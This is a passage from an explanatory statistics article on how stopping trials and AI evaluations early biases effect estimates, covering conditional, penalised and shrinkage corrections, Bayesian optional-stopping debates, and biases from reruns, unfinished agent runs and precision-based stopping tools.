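In the same paper's simulations, removing the bias makes the estimates less precise. When the true benefit is 14 points, the naive estimates from trials that continue average 11.3 points, with a standard deviation of 3.8. The conditionally unbiased estimates average 14.0, with a standard deviation of 7.1. The root mean squared error, which combines bias and scatter, is 4.7 points for the naive estimate and 7.1 for the unbiased one. The naive estimate also has the smaller error when the true benefit is 10 or 18 points. Conditional maximum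 likelihood does worse than the conditionally unbiased estimate in this setting, because it has about the same scatter and still overstates the benefit by 1.4 points when the true value is 14.

The investigators cut the sample size mid-trial, and according to the paper, only median-unbiased methods can account for that change, so most of the estimates in the table would be unavailable for the actual trial. This flexibility is a strong practical argument for median-unbiased estimates, even though they do little to reduce conditional bias.

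### A cancer trial that stops at its first look

Asikanius and colleagues construct a fictional cancer trial in which the conditional correction lowers the estimate. The main outcome is the time until the disease progresses or the patient dies. The trial is planned for 230 such events, with an interim look after about 152 (an information fraction of 66%). At that look, the hazard ratio is 0.61, a 39% reduction in the rate of progression or death. The p-value is 0.002, below the stopping boundary of 0.012, so the trial stops.

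The median-unbiased estimate is also 0.61, because it always equals the uncorrected estimate after a stop at the first look. Whitehead's correction gives 0.62. The conditional correction gives 0.78, which lowers the estimated reduction in the rate from 39% to 22%.

The boundary explains the difference. With 152 events, the trial can stop only if the observed hazard ratio is about 0.67 or lower. If the true value were 0.62, most trials would stop at the look, and the estimates from all trials, stopped or completed, would average close to 0.61. If it were 0.78, only about one trial in six would stop, but the estimates from those trials would also average about 0.61. Both corrections are valid, but 0.62 is based on the average over all trials of this design, and 0.78 on the average over only those that stopped at the look.

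The conditional estimate looks reasonable here because the result is far enough past the boundary. Repeating the calculation with the same boundary and number of events shows that the estimate quickly looks less reasonable as the observed result gets closer to the boundary. The penalised estimate in the table is a compromise between the naive and conditional estimates.

| Observed hazard ratio | Whitehead | Penalised | Conditional |
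|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.89 | about 2.0 |

An observed hazard ratio of 0.65 crosses the boundary and would stop the trial for benefit, but based on the conditional estimate, the treatment would appear to double the rate of progression or death. Any observed value between about 0.63 and the boundary leads to a conditional estimate of no benefit or harm. The analyst would then have to report that the treatment probably did not work, even though the monitoring board had stopped the trial for benefit.

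Marschner, Schou and Martin (2022), in *Estimation of the treatment effect following a clinical trial*, call this a fundamental problem with the conditional estimate. Their penalised estimate maximises

−½(z − θ√I)² − λ log P(T = t | θ),

where z is the test statistic, I the information and P(T = t | θ) the probability of ending at the observed stage. Setting λ = 0 gives the naive estimate and λ = 1 the conditional one. Marschner and colleagues choose the value in between that gives an estimate of exactly zero effect when the result lies exactly on the boundary. Any result beyond the boundary then gives an estimate in the direction of benefit. In the cancer trial, λ is about 0.89.

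The penalised estimate removes the contradiction and behaves sensibly close to the boundary, as the last row of the table shows. Its weakness is that λ is chosen by convention. There is no reason in the data to treat a result on the boundary as zero effect, and in the cancer trial such a result would have a p-value of 0.012, which is fairly good evidence that the treatment works. Marschner and colleagues tested the method in simulations and on ENZAMET, a prostate cancer trial, and found little bias among trials that stopped early. They recommend it only as a supplement to a conventional primary analysis, which seems the right role for it.

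### Should the estimate depend on when the trial stopped?

*Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* slightly favours conditional estimates because unconditional ones tend to be biased once the reader knows when the trial stopped. *An information metric for comparing and assessing informative interim decisions* (2025) goes further and calls an analysis that ignores the stop "artificially optimistic", because it treats weaker results as possible when the stopping rule had already excluded them. It also acknowledges that conditioning greatly increases the uncertainty when a result is close to the stopping boundary.

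*Let Them Peek* (Perini, Garrard and colleagues, 2026) gives similar advice for commercial experiments. It describes a system at Meta for stopping A/B tests, which compare versions of an online product. On about 2,000 past tests, the system cut the average duration by 43%. The researchers recommend either a conditional estimate after an early stop or a prior that pulls large effects towards zero. However, the system checks results daily from the fifth day, so a test may often stop soon after crossing its boundary, when conditional estimates are least stable.

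Asikanius and colleagues are reluctant to put conditional estimates in the official product information that doctors use. They object that these estimates are imprecise, can give contradictory results, and lack confidence intervals with guaranteed coverage. They prefer the median-unbiased estimate because its confidence interval and p-value come from the same ranking of outcomes, so the three are unlikely to conflict. But they want regulators, companies and academics to debate the question further before settling on a standard.

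Berckmoes, Ivanova and Molenberghs (2018), in *Conditional bias reduction can be dangerous*, give the most extreme example. An experimenter collects n measurements with a true mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. She stops if their sum is zero or more and otherwise collects n more. The average absolute error of the ordinary mean shrinks towards zero as n grows, but that of the conditional maximum likelihood estimate is infinite for every n.

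This happens for the same reason as the 0% estimate in the ten-then-twenty example, except that here the scale has no lower limit. With 100 measurements, a mean of 0.01 triggers a stop and gives a conditional estimate of about −1, and a mean of 0.001 gives about −10. The estimate falls without limit as the mean approaches the boundary from above, and such results are common enough to make the average error infinite. The ordinary mean has an average error of about 0.07.

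This experiment has an unusually lenient stopping rule, since half of all experiments with no true effect stop at the first look. A stricter boundary does not solve the problem, because normally distributed results can land just beyond any boundary, and the conditional estimate then falls without limit in the same way. The proof shows that conditional estimates should not be an automatic default, but it does not show that they are usually bad, because an average can be infinite even when most of the individual errors are modest.

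The same three statisticians were more favourable in an earlier paper, *On the sample mean after a group sequential trial* (2017), where they found it plausible to recommend the conditional estimate if the first look came very early and the ordinary mean otherwise. An early look creates the largest conditional bias, so correction is most needed there, but it also provides the least data from which to estimate the correction.

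Judging by these examples, it is more useful to distinguish results by how far they lie beyond the boundary. When the cancer trial's observed hazard ratio is 0.55, every method gives an estimate between 0.55 and 0.58, so the choice of method hardly matters. When it is 0.65, the estimates range from a clear benefit to serious harm. With a range that wide, the trial has shown that the treatment probably works but not how well, and no estimator can supply the missing information. A large gap between the naive and conditional estimates is a sign of this problem, so it is worth knowing about even if the conditional estimate is a poor choice for the headline figure.

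### What happens to confidence intervals

Early stopping also affects the ordinary 95% confidence interval. Robertson, Burnett and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Intervals for Adaptive Trial Designs II*, simulated MUSEC with a true benefit equal to its observed 13.7 points. The ordinary interval contained the true value in 94.5% of all trials but in only 90.7% of those that stopped early, and every interval that missed in this second group lay entirely above the true value. When the true benefit was smaller, few trials stopped early, but coverage among those that did could fall below 50%.

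Conditional intervals restore the coverage but can be much wider than ordinary ones. Among trials that stopped early in the same simulation, the standard conditional interval averaged 131 percentage points in width, compared with 22 or 23 for the ordinary interval. It excluded zero in only 18% of these trials, although all of them had stopped for a significant benefit. A restricted version averaged 24 points, but it can contain no values at all when the result is very close to the boundary. The interval for the penalised estimate averaged 30 points, always excluded zero and had 99.3% coverage. In one example at the boundary, however, it did not contain the penalised estimate.

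The repeated confidence interval is simpler. It replaces the usual multiplier of 1.96 standard errors with the stopping boundary at that look. In the cancer trial, the boundary is 2.51, which widens the interval for the hazard ratio from 0.44–0.84 to 0.41–0.92. The interval always agrees with the test, and investigators can use it even if they continue after crossing the boundary. Among MUSEC trials that stopped early, it contained the true value 99.5% of the time, with an average width of 33 points. Among trials that continued, coverage fell as low as 73% when the true benefit was so large that continuing was very unlikely. Robertson and colleagues decline to name a best method because the choice depends on whether coverage, width or agreement with the test matters most.

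### Several treatments, several outcomes, and random stopping

Recent papers extend these corrections to more complicated trials, such as platform trials, which test several treatments against a shared control group and can add new treatments partway through. The analysis of a second treatment added later may use control patients who enrolled before it joined. Those patients also contributed to the interim result that kept the first treatment in the trial, so the selection can bias the estimate for the second. *On the inclusion of non-concurrent controls in platform trials* (2025) calculates this bias, given that the first treatment continued, and subtracts it. The bias depends on the first treatment's true effect, so the analyst has to estimate that effect, and the estimate may itself need correcting for the same interim decision.

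*Informative Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Graphical Group Sequential Test Procedures* (2026) deals with trials that test several hypotheses over several looks at the data. It replaces median-unbiased estimates with median-conservative ones, so that there is at least a 50% chance that none of the estimates exceeds its true effect. This protects against exaggeration across the whole set of results but makes each estimate more conservative. With two independent effects, for example, each estimate would need about a 71% chance of being no higher than the true effect.

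Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference after selection on randomized p-values*, change the stopping decision instead of correcting the estimate afterwards. Their method splits a p-value into two parts, one for deciding whether to stop and one for the later analysis. In the default version, both parts start as the square root of the p-value, and one of them, chosen by coin toss, is multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1. If the treatment has no effect, the two parts are independent, so stopping on one does not distort the other. Another version uses the whole p-value in the final analysis and accounts for the randomised stopping decision.

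Randomising the stopping rule makes conditional estimates more stable. With a fixed boundary, only results beyond it stop the experiment, so barely crossing it is strong evidence of a lucky result. That evidence is weaker under the randomised rule, because results short of the boundary sometimes stop the experiment too. Perry and Witten construct confidence intervals with correct conditional coverage, along with matching point estimates, and report better performance than existing methods in several settings, including repeated testing.

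The drawback is that good evidence may fail to stop the experiment. Suppose the rule is to stop when the first part is 0.05 or less. The square root of a p-value of 0.01 is 0.10, so the experiment stops only if the coin selects that part and the random number is at most one half, a probability of 25%. Only a p-value of 0.0025 or less guarantees a stop. In a software test, failing to stop means collecting more data. In a clinical trial, a monitoring board would have to use a random number to determine whether patients continue to receive what looks like the worse treatment, which would be hard to justify to those patients.

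## Does a Bayesian analysis remove the problem?

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the true effect before the experiment, and updates it with the data to get a posterior. The posterior does not depend on the stopping rule, so some Bayesians conclude that early stopping does no harm. They are right if the prior matches the distribution of true effects across experiments of this kind. If the prior is too vague or too optimistic, estimates from experiments stopped early will still be too high.

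### The stopping rule principle

The data influence the posterior only through the likelihood, the probability of the observed data for each possible true effect. Suppose the agent in the ten-then-twenty example succeeds on 8 of its first 10 tasks and the evaluator stops. If the true success rate is p, any particular sequence of 8 successes and 2 failures has probability p⁸(1 − p)², the same as in a test fixed at ten tasks. The stopping rule determines what the evaluator would have done after other results, but those results did not occur.

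For a completed run, the stopping rule changes the likelihood only by a constant factor. In a fixed test, 12 successes in 20 tasks can occur in 125,970 different orders. If the test instead stops after ten tasks when at least 8 have succeeded, only 115,275 of those orders reach the twentieth task. The likelihood is p¹²(1 − p)⁸ multiplied by 125,970 in the first case and by 115,275 in the second. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1, which cancels the constant.

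According to the stopping rule principle, the reason for stopping should not affect the conclusions, provided that it depended only on the observed data. James Berger and Robert Wolpert defended the principle at length in their 1988 monograph on likelihood. *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018) quotes Jimmie Savage, an early advocate of Bayesian statistics, who learned the principle from George Barnard in 1952. Savage at first thought it "patently wrong" and later could hardly believe that anyone resisted it. The lectures also note that bias, which is an average over results that might have occurred, does not exist as a concept in a purely Bayesian analysis.

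An analyst can still calculate how a Bayesian estimate would perform over many repetitions of the study. Robertson and colleagues think this is worth doing because they find it intuitively unappealing to ignore the design altogether.

### When the prior is right

Suppose the evaluator's prior is a Beta(10,10) distribution, a bell-shaped curve centred on 50% with about two thirds of its weight between 39% and 61%. This prior carries the same weight as 10 successes in 20 earlier tasks, so the posterior mean after s successes in n tasks is (10 + s)/(20 + n). After 8 successes in 10 tasks, the posterior mean is 18/30, or 60%, whether or not the evaluator could have stopped there.

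If the true success rates of a large population of agents follow this prior, about 9.6% of runs stop early, with an average score of 83.5%. The true rates of the agents in those runs average 61.2%, and so do the posterior means. Among runs with exactly 8 successes in 10, the true rates average 60%. The posterior mean is thus calibrated, meaning that among all runs with a given estimate, the average true rate equals that estimate. Early stopping does not change this, because it selects runs by their results, which the posterior already takes into account.

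This average covers many agents with different true rates, while conditional bias is an average over repeated runs of the same agent. In a commentary on inflated research findings, Senn (2008) distinguishes the "forward expectation" of observed effects given the true effect from the "backward expectation" of true effects given the observed one. An estimate can be correct on average in one sense but not in the other. For an agent with a true rate of 50%, the posterior means from early stops average 60.7%, a conditional bias of +10.7 points. For an agent with a true rate of 80%, they average 62.4%, which is 17.6 points too low. Such errors cancel over the whole population, but calibration does not guarantee that the estimates for any one agent are unbiased.

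### When the prior is too generous

The results depend heavily on the prior:

| Prior | Estimate after 8 of 10 | Average at early stops, true rate 50% | Average at early stops, true rate 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (naive estimate) | 80% | 82.1% | 87.1% |
| Flat, Beta(1,1) | 75% | 76.8% | 80.9% |
| Centred on 50%, Beta(10,10) | 60% | 60.7% | 62.4% |
| Centred on 80%, Beta(16,4) | 80% | 80.7% | 82.4% |

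A flat prior, under which every success rate is equally plausible, removes only a small part of the exaggeration for the weaker agent. The optimistic prior in the last row has as much weight as the Beta(10,10) prior, but it leaves a score of 8 out of 10 unchanged.

Suppose the true rates follow the Beta(10,10) distribution but the evaluator uses a flat prior. In a fixed test of ten tasks, her estimates would still be right on average, because overestimates after good results would cancel underestimates after poor ones. Stopping on good results selects the overestimates, so her estimates at early stops average 77.9%, about 17 points above the average true rate in those cases, 61.2%. If she ran the other ten tasks in those cases, the excess would fall to about 9 points. Stopping early makes a poor prior more harmful because there is less data to outweigh it.

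The same thing happens in simulated clinical trials. *Covariate Adjustment in Bayesian Adaptive Randomized Controlled Trials* (2022) finds that trials overestimate the effect when they use a rule to stop once the posterior probability of benefit reaches 0.99.

Massonnaud, Manns and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of interim analyses on Bayesian and frequentist operating characteristics*, show why repeated looks also affect Bayesian trials. With a flat prior, the posterior probability of benefit equals one minus the one-sided p-value. Stopping when that probability exceeds 97.5% is therefore the same as stopping when an ordinary test statistic exceeds 1.96, and extra looks add just as many false positives.

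They also distinguish the investigator's prior, used to analyze the trial, from an outside reviewer's prior, used to generate the true effects in their simulations. More looks at the data made the results more sensitive to disagreement between the two priors. Even when the priors agreed, a conclusion that the treatment worked was weaker evidence after repeated looks. Their study concerns that yes-or-no conclusion, not the estimated size of the effect. Stricter thresholds can control the false positive rate, but they cannot guarantee a given level of reliability to reviewers with different priors.

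### The argument over optional stopping

Psychologists have had a version of this dispute, mostly about tests that use Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, the Bayes factor equals the posterior odds.

In 2014 Jeffrey Rouder argued that optional stopping (looking at the results to decide whether to collect more) is no problem for Bayesians. De Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, describe and repeat his simulation. Half of 40,000 experiments had a true mean of zero, and the rest had a true mean drawn from a standard normal distribution, which was also the prior. Each experiment continued until the odds reached 10 to 1 for either hypothesis or it had 25 observations. The odds were still accurate. Among experiments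 with odds of 3.5 to 1 for a zero mean, the true mean was zero about 3.5 times as often as it was not. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) treats this as a theorem that holds for any stopping rule, and extends it to some priors that cannot be sampled from.

De Heide and Grünwald accept the theorem but object that Rouder drew the true effects from the same prior that he used in the analysis. They ran a similar simulation with a popular default test, whose prior is a heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution with half its weight on effects larger than one standard deviation. When they set the true effect at 0.3 standard deviations, the odds were slightly inaccurate for experiments of fixed size and much more inaccurate with optional stopping. In experiments that stopped early, the odds for a real effect were too high.

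Their disagreement is about whether the prior describes what the researcher believes. De Heide and Grünwald test this with a bet on a coin's true chance of heads. The bettor wins 11 cents if the chance is within one percentage point of 0% or 100%, and loses a dollar if it is between 49% and 51%. Under a standard default prior for coins, the extreme values are about ten times as likely as the middle ones, so the bet is favourable. They asked Bayesians who were willing to use that prior in a test, and most said they would refuse the bet.

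Rouder's result therefore gives little reassurance about default priors, which researchers choose for mathematical convenience. Many Bayes factors do limit false positives, whatever the researcher believes. If the null hypothesis is a single value and is true, the chance that the Bayes factor against it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the researcher checks the data. But the estimate of a real effect can still be too large.

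### Selecting one result from many

In 1994 Philip Dawid described a related puzzle. If a researcher tests many treatments and reports the one with the most extreme result, a standard Bayesian analysis gives the same estimate as if she had tested only that treatment. Senn (2008) recasts Dawid's puzzle as a hierarchical model, in which the prior is itself uncertain, and finds that the answer depends disturbingly on how the analyst specifies the prior.

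Suppose ten agents each attempt ten tasks, and the best of them succeeds on 8. With a Beta(10,10) prior, that agent's estimated success rate is 60%. The other nine agents' scores don't affect this estimate, because the analysis assumes that the distribution of true rates is already known.

Suppose instead that the evaluator thinks the agents' true rates all come from one distribution, which is equally likely to be Beta(10,10) or Beta(16,4). If she tests only one agent and it scores 8 of 10, her estimate is 76%, because that score is more likely under the more optimistic distribution. If nine other agents have each scored 5 of 10, the optimistic distribution becomes very implausible and her estimate for the best agent falls to 60%. Senn (2013) writes in *Dawid's Selection Paradox* that a prior on the prior partly restores the frequentist intuition that selection matters. The same reasoning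 applies to early stopping, because runs that never triggered a stop help to show which prior is realistic, and a reader who sees only the striking run lacks that information.

Senn (2012), in *A Paradox of Prior Probabilities*, says that an analyst would need dozens, hundreds or even thousands of true drug effects to justify the shape of a typical prior from data. Even a prior that is vague about the effect of one drug amounts to a precise claim about how effects vary across drugs.

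### Learning the prior from past trials

Hughes and Pocock simulated the bias in a 1988 paper, where they also proposed shrinking the estimates from trials stopped early. Before the trial, the investigators specify how plausible different treatment effects are. If it stops early, they combine this prior with the data, which pulls the estimate towards the prior's median. Hughes and Pocock warned that an overoptimistic prior would produce little or no shrinkage. They said the method "works best in the hands of prior specifiers who are realists by nature" (quoted by Robertson and colleagues).

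Pocock's borderline case of 66 events split 46 to 20, an observed risk reduction of 57%, illustrates the effect of an optimistic prior. Using a normal approximation on the logarithmic scale, a prior centred on no effect, with a 95% chance that the true relative risk is between 0.5 and 2, gives an estimated reduction of 41%. An equally wide prior centred on a 50% reduction gives an estimate of 54%.

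A realistic prior is easier to choose with a record of past results. Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020), in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, collected one main result from each of 23,747 randomized trials in the Cochrane database of medical reviews. They divided each estimate by its standard error to get a z-value, which equals the true signal-to-noise ratio (the true effect divided by the standard error) plus random noise with a variance of 1. They fitted the z-values with a mixture of four bell curves centred on zero. Subtracting 1 from the variance of each curve removes the noise and leaves the distribution of true signal-to-noise ratios. Their shrunken estimate of a trial's effect is its standard error multiplied by the average true ratio among trials with the same z-value.

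The median trial had only a 13% chance of detecting its true effect, mostly because treatments often work less well than their developers hoped. When a trial with power that low reaches significance, it overstates the effect by a factor of 2.9 on average. Across all the trials, a result that is only just significant typically overstates the effect by a factor of 1.7. This is the winner's curse, in which results selected for being large tend to exceed the true value. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) warns that a stricter significance threshold can make it worse by reducing power.

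If a trial stops exactly on MUSEC's interim boundary, with a z-value of 2.80 and an observed benefit of 15.8 percentage points, shrinkage based on the Cochrane distribution reduces the estimate to 11.2 points. The conditional maximum likelihood estimate falls without limit at such a boundary, so shrinkage is far more stable where correction matters most.

The answer still depends on which past trials the analyst uses. *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error* (2020) applies the method to 178 placebo-controlled phase 3 trials, the large trials that come late in a drug's development. For a just-significant result there, the method divides the observed effect by only 1.15, compared with about 1.6 for the full Cochrane collection. Based on these phase 3 trials, the estimate for the MUSEC boundary would be 13.8 points.

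Early stopping complicates the method, which assumes that the signal-to-noise ratio does not depend on the standard error. Halfway through a trial, the standard error is about 1.4 times as large as it will be at the end, so the same true effect has a smaller ratio. If the Cochrane distribution describes trials at their planned end, it is too optimistic for a trial analyzed halfway through. Adjusting for this lowers the estimate from 11.2 to 9.7 points. De Heide and Grünwald raise a similar problem with default priors for regression, which change shape as data arrive, so it is unclear which version to use at an unplanned stop.

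Despite these difficulties, priors learned from past trials seem to reduce error. *Meta analysis with a single trial* tests such priors on synthetic data and by cross-validation, where the prior is learned from some trials and tested on others. The priors substantially reduced mean squared error. For estimates of a treatment's average effect across studies, the improvement was equivalent to doubling the sample size.

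Van Zwet and colleagues expect both camps to object that a particular trial is not just another draw from tens of thousands of trials, and they offer their estimate as a supplement to other analyses. A database that is missing trials with disappointing results will also yield too optimistic a prior. In the JAMA dispute over STOPIT-2, Goodman, Berry and Wittes called shrinkage the proper remedy for an implausibly large effect in a single trial. The STOPIT-2 team replied that other solutions were needed until reports of truncated trials focused on shrunken estimates.

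### A prior for a new AI model

An evaluator testing a new AI model could build a prior from the scores of earlier models on the same test, or from the new model's completed scores on related tests. Earlier models from the same developer are usually the closest matches, but there may be only a few. If their evaluations were also stopped on good results, the prior will have the same bias. Default priors avoid these problems but provide little shrinkage. In the software Pilditch describes, the default for a group of pass-or-fail items puts 95% of its weight on typical success rates between about 5% and 95%.

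When models improve quickly, earlier models' scores may be a poor basis for a prior. If evaluators chose a Beta(10,10) prior because earlier models succeeded about half the time, a new model with a true success rate of 80% would get an average estimate of 62.4% in tests that stopped early. In a test for a dangerous capability, an underestimate that large could do more harm than the overestimate the prior was meant to correct.

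The evaluator could instead extend the trend in past scores and widen the prior to reflect how far similar forecasts have missed. Suppose this gives a prior centred on 65% with the weight of only five tasks. At early stops, the average estimate for the model with a true rate of 80% is now 79.8%. But if progress has stalled and the true rate is 50%, the average is 76.4%, so the estimates are nearly the same whether the model has improved a lot or not at all. Running the other ten tasks would leave the first average at about 80% and lower the second to 65.9%, widening the gap from 3 points to 14.

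## How does the same bias enter AI benchmark and agent evaluations?

An evaluator can inflate an AI model's score by ending a run while the score is high, by adding runs only when the first score is disappointing, by reporting only the runs that finished, or by testing several versions and publishing the best. The formulas for a two-stage experiment cover the first two. Unfinished runs are a missing-data problem, and publishing the best version is selection across runs, which inflates the score even if every run reaches its planned end. Researchers have measured a little of this selection on a public leaderboard and have tested a tool that stops an evaluation once the estimate is precise enough. No study seems to have compared AI evaluation runs stopped on a good score with completed ones, as STOPIT-2 did for medical trials.

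### Stopping, or running the test again

Suppose a model's true success rate is 50%, and a run of 100 questions has a standard error of 5 points. The evaluator stops after the first run if the model scores at least 50%, and otherwise runs another 100 questions. This is the same stopping rule as ending a 200-question test halfway because the score looks good, even if she thinks of the second run as giving the model another chance.

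If she averages the two runs, the two-stage formulas apply directly. Half of the first runs reach the target, with an average score of 54.0%. The others end at 48.0% on average after the second run, and the overall average is 51.0%. The bias is larger if she doesn't average:

| After a first score below 50%, the evaluator | Average reported score |
|---|---|
| reports it anyway | 50.0% |
| runs again and averages both | 51.0% |
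| runs again and reports only the new score | 52.0% |
| runs again and reports the higher score | 52.4% |

These figures assume new questions in each run. If she reruns the same 100 questions, only the randomness in the model's answers can change the score. Suppose the model has a 90% chance of success on half of the questions and a 10% chance on the rest. Its score still averages 50%, but the standard error between reruns is 3 points instead of 5, and the biases in the table shrink in proportion. A model that always gives the same answers would produce no bias.

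Arviv and colleagues used stored results from 206 vision-language models to compare 1,000 pairs of models, stopping each comparison as soon as the difference was significant. When two models were more than 2 points apart, this usually saved at least 60% of the test examples. The paper does not report how much larger the differences were at the stopping point than on the full benchmark. That comparison would measure the bias from stopping on a good result, and the stored results contain the data for it.

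In another of their experiments, the evaluator discards any model that scores below 60 points and tests the rest until the interval around each score extends no more than 2 points either way. This used 30% of the full budget and removed 86 models early. The discarded models' scores are probably somewhat too low, as happens whenever testing stops because of a poor result.

### Runs that do not finish

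Agent runs can crash, stall or hit a time limit. If a successful run finishes with probability c1 and an unsuccessful one with probability c0, the success rate among finished runs is

p × c1 / [p × c1 + (1 − p) × c0].

The reported rate equals the true rate p only if successful and unsuccessful runs are equally likely to finish (c1 = c0). If p is 50%, and 95% of successful runs finish but only 80% of unsuccessful ones do, the reported rate is 54.3%. An agent that is stuck is more likely to run out of time than one that is making progress, so leaving out unfinished runs usually overstates the agent's success rate.

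Counting every run that hits its budget limit as a failure avoids this bias, but the result then describes success within that budget. *Optimal stopping*, an announcement from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that fixed-budget evaluations can systematically underestimate what agents can do.

A recent test of hacking ability shows how to check whether missing runs matter. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both OpenAI models broke into a simulated, well-secured company network in "every completed run". GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, before an unrelated infrastructure problem halted its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Counting that run as a failure would lower GPT-6 Astra's success rate only from 100% to 92%, so leaving it out makes little difference.

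The counts also fit a plan of 12 runs per model, which would have ruled out stopping early because of a good result. Chance still matters with so few runs, since 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%.

### Sorted questions, repeated questions and cheap reruns

Benchmark questions may run from easy to hard, whereas patients don't usually join a trial in order of how ill they are. Suppose a model's chance of success falls steadily from 90% on the first question to 10% on the last. Its true score is 50%, but it averages 80% on the first quarter of the test and 70% on the first half. An evaluator who always stops halfway, without looking at any results, would overstate the model's score by 20 points.

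Running tasks in parallel can also bias the score of an evaluation stopped early, because quick tasks finish first and may be the easy ones. Shuffling the questions removes the bias caused by sorting them, but not the bias caused by different finishing times. Pilditch warns that Inspect, AISI's evaluation software, doesn't shuffle by default.

Repeated questions create a different problem. If an evaluator asks 200 questions ten times each, she has 2,000 results but only 200 questions. With m repetitions per question and a correlation of ρ between answers to the same question, the number of independent results that would carry the same information is

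n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ].

For the model with a 90% chance on half of the questions and 10% on the rest, ρ is 0.64, so 2,000 results carry as much information as 296 independent ones. If she treats them as 2,000 independent results, she will calculate a standard error of 1.1 points instead of 2.9. Even a single test with the usual threshold of 1.96 would then falsely show an improvement about 23% of the time instead of 2.5%, so a stopping rule based on that threshold would end the evaluation by chance much more often than she intended.

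This calculation applies when she wants to know how the model would do on similar new questions. If she cares only about these 200, the choice of questions adds no error, and repeating them is a good way to reduce the remaining randomness.

The pooling that Wald's identity justifies can also give a biased estimate when questions differ in difficulty. AISI's *Early Stopping*, part of the Inspect documentation, suggests skipping a question's remaining repetitions once the model has answered it correctly, or incorrectly, several times. Suppose an evaluator repeats each question up to ten times but stops after three if the first three results are identical. The model has a 10% chance of answering correctly on half of the questions and a 50% chance on the rest, so its true score is 30%. Averaging the questions' scores gives 27.5%, because the evaluator often records 0% on the harder questions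 after three failures. Dividing all successes by all attempts gives 35.1%, because the easier questions get more repetitions and therefore too much weight.

AI evaluations are easier to repeat than medical trials because a new run harms nobody and often costs little. An evaluator who doubts a striking score can repeat the test, but cheap reruns also make it easy to keep trying until the score improves. Some agent tests are expensive, however. Pilditch notes that a single task can use hundreds of dollars' worth of computation.

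### Stopping when the estimate is precise

Stopping an evaluation when the uncertainty interval is narrow enough is much safer than stopping on a good score. For normally distributed scores, the interval's width depends on the spread of the results, which is independent of their average. This stopping rule therefore doesn't favour high or low averages, and the final average is unbiased.

Pass/fail results are different because their spread depends on the success rate. The estimated variance of one result is p̂(1 − p̂), which is largest at 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. An agent with a true rate of 90% that has been lucky so far will appear more consistent, so its run will end sooner. Putting this into the covariance formula for a stopped average gives an approximate bias of

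(2p − 1) / E[N],

where E[N] is again the expected number of trials. The bias pushes scores away from 50%, upwards for good agents and downwards for poor ones.

The bias is usually tiny when an evaluator stops once the interval around the score is narrow enough. Suppose she wants a 97% interval 5 points wide. At a true rate of 90%, she needs about 680 independent trials, and the bias is +0.12 points, roughly a tenth of the standard error. A lucky score of 91% would shorten the run only to about 620 trials. At a true rate of 5%, she needs about 360 trials, and the bias is −0.25 points.

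The rule breaks down when the true success rate is close to zero. At a rate of 1%, the same calculation calls for only 75 trials, and 47% of runs that long would contain no successes. In those runs the interval would look very narrow, even though the evaluator had learned very little about a rare ability.

### How well optstop works

Pilditch's software, optstop, applies precision-based stopping to AI evaluations. It uses a Bayesian model that allows for differences between questions, and it can also stop when the interval is no longer shrinking much. Pilditch tested it with a target width of 5 points in nine settings, which combined three score types (pass/fail, ordered and continuous) with three performance levels (low, middle and high). Each setting had about 2,000 trials (200 questions, ten repetitions). Every run went to its planned end while the software recorded where it would have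 stopped, so the shortened and full runs came from the same data.

Stopping early would have saved between 57% and 97% of the trials, with an average of 81%. Savings were largest for continuous scores, because each result carries more information than a pass or fail. Pilditch then subtracted the score at the stopping point from the full-run score and pooled the nine differences. The average difference was +0.0003 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 97% interval from −0.002 to +0.003. This is good evidence that the software did not seriously distort scores in these tests, though weaker than the narrow interval suggests.

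One reason is that the comparison includes only questions the model had attempted before the stop. In the three continuous settings, the run would have stopped after 54, 142 and 100 trials, before reaching all 200 questions. The pooled figure therefore leaves out most of the error from skipping questions. Comparing the overall scores includes that error, and the largest difference was 0.022, or 2.2 points, which is still within the precision target.

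The pooled figure is also weak evidence about pass/fail scores, where theory predicts a bias. The three pass/fail settings supply only about 5% of its weight, based on the published intervals. Their differences were +0.6, −1.1 and +0.5 points. In the setting with a score of about 5%, the interval ran from −1.0 to +2.5 points, which is far too wide to detect a bias of a quarter of a point.

Pilditch also replayed each setting's data with the questions in 15 different random orders, and all 135 replays stopped early. For pass/fail and continuous scores, the interval at the stopping point contained the full-run estimate in all 90 replays. However, which questions came up early shifted the lowest pass/fail score by up to 1.2 points, which is a lot for a score of about 5%. With ordered scores, stopping early saved 96–97% of trials in the shuffled runs, compared with 57–92% in the original order.

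To avoid missing rare successes, optstop is slower to stop when the estimated success rate is below 1%. It multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target. None of the nine settings had a score low enough to trigger this adjustment, so Pilditch tested it on simulated data with a true rate of 0.65%. Without the adjustment, the software stopped after 120 trials and estimated 2.7%, about four times the true rate. With it, the software stopped after 910 trials and estimated 0.8%.

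The error in the 2.7% estimate is in the opposite direction to the bias the formula predicts. The likely cause is the software's prior, which is centred on 50% and strongly influences the estimate when there are almost no successes. The simulation also switched on the caution at 10% instead of the default 1%. If the software compares the 2.7% estimate with the default threshold, the caution would not switch on, and the run would stop too early. An evaluator looking for a rare and dangerous ability should therefore check this threshold.

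In a separate simulation, the intervals contained the true success rate about 80% of the time, instead of the intended 94%. Early stopping did not cause the shortfall, because the simulated tests had a fixed size of 20, 50 or 100 questions with ten repetitions each. Pilditch attributes it partly to the limited data and partly to the quantity being estimated.

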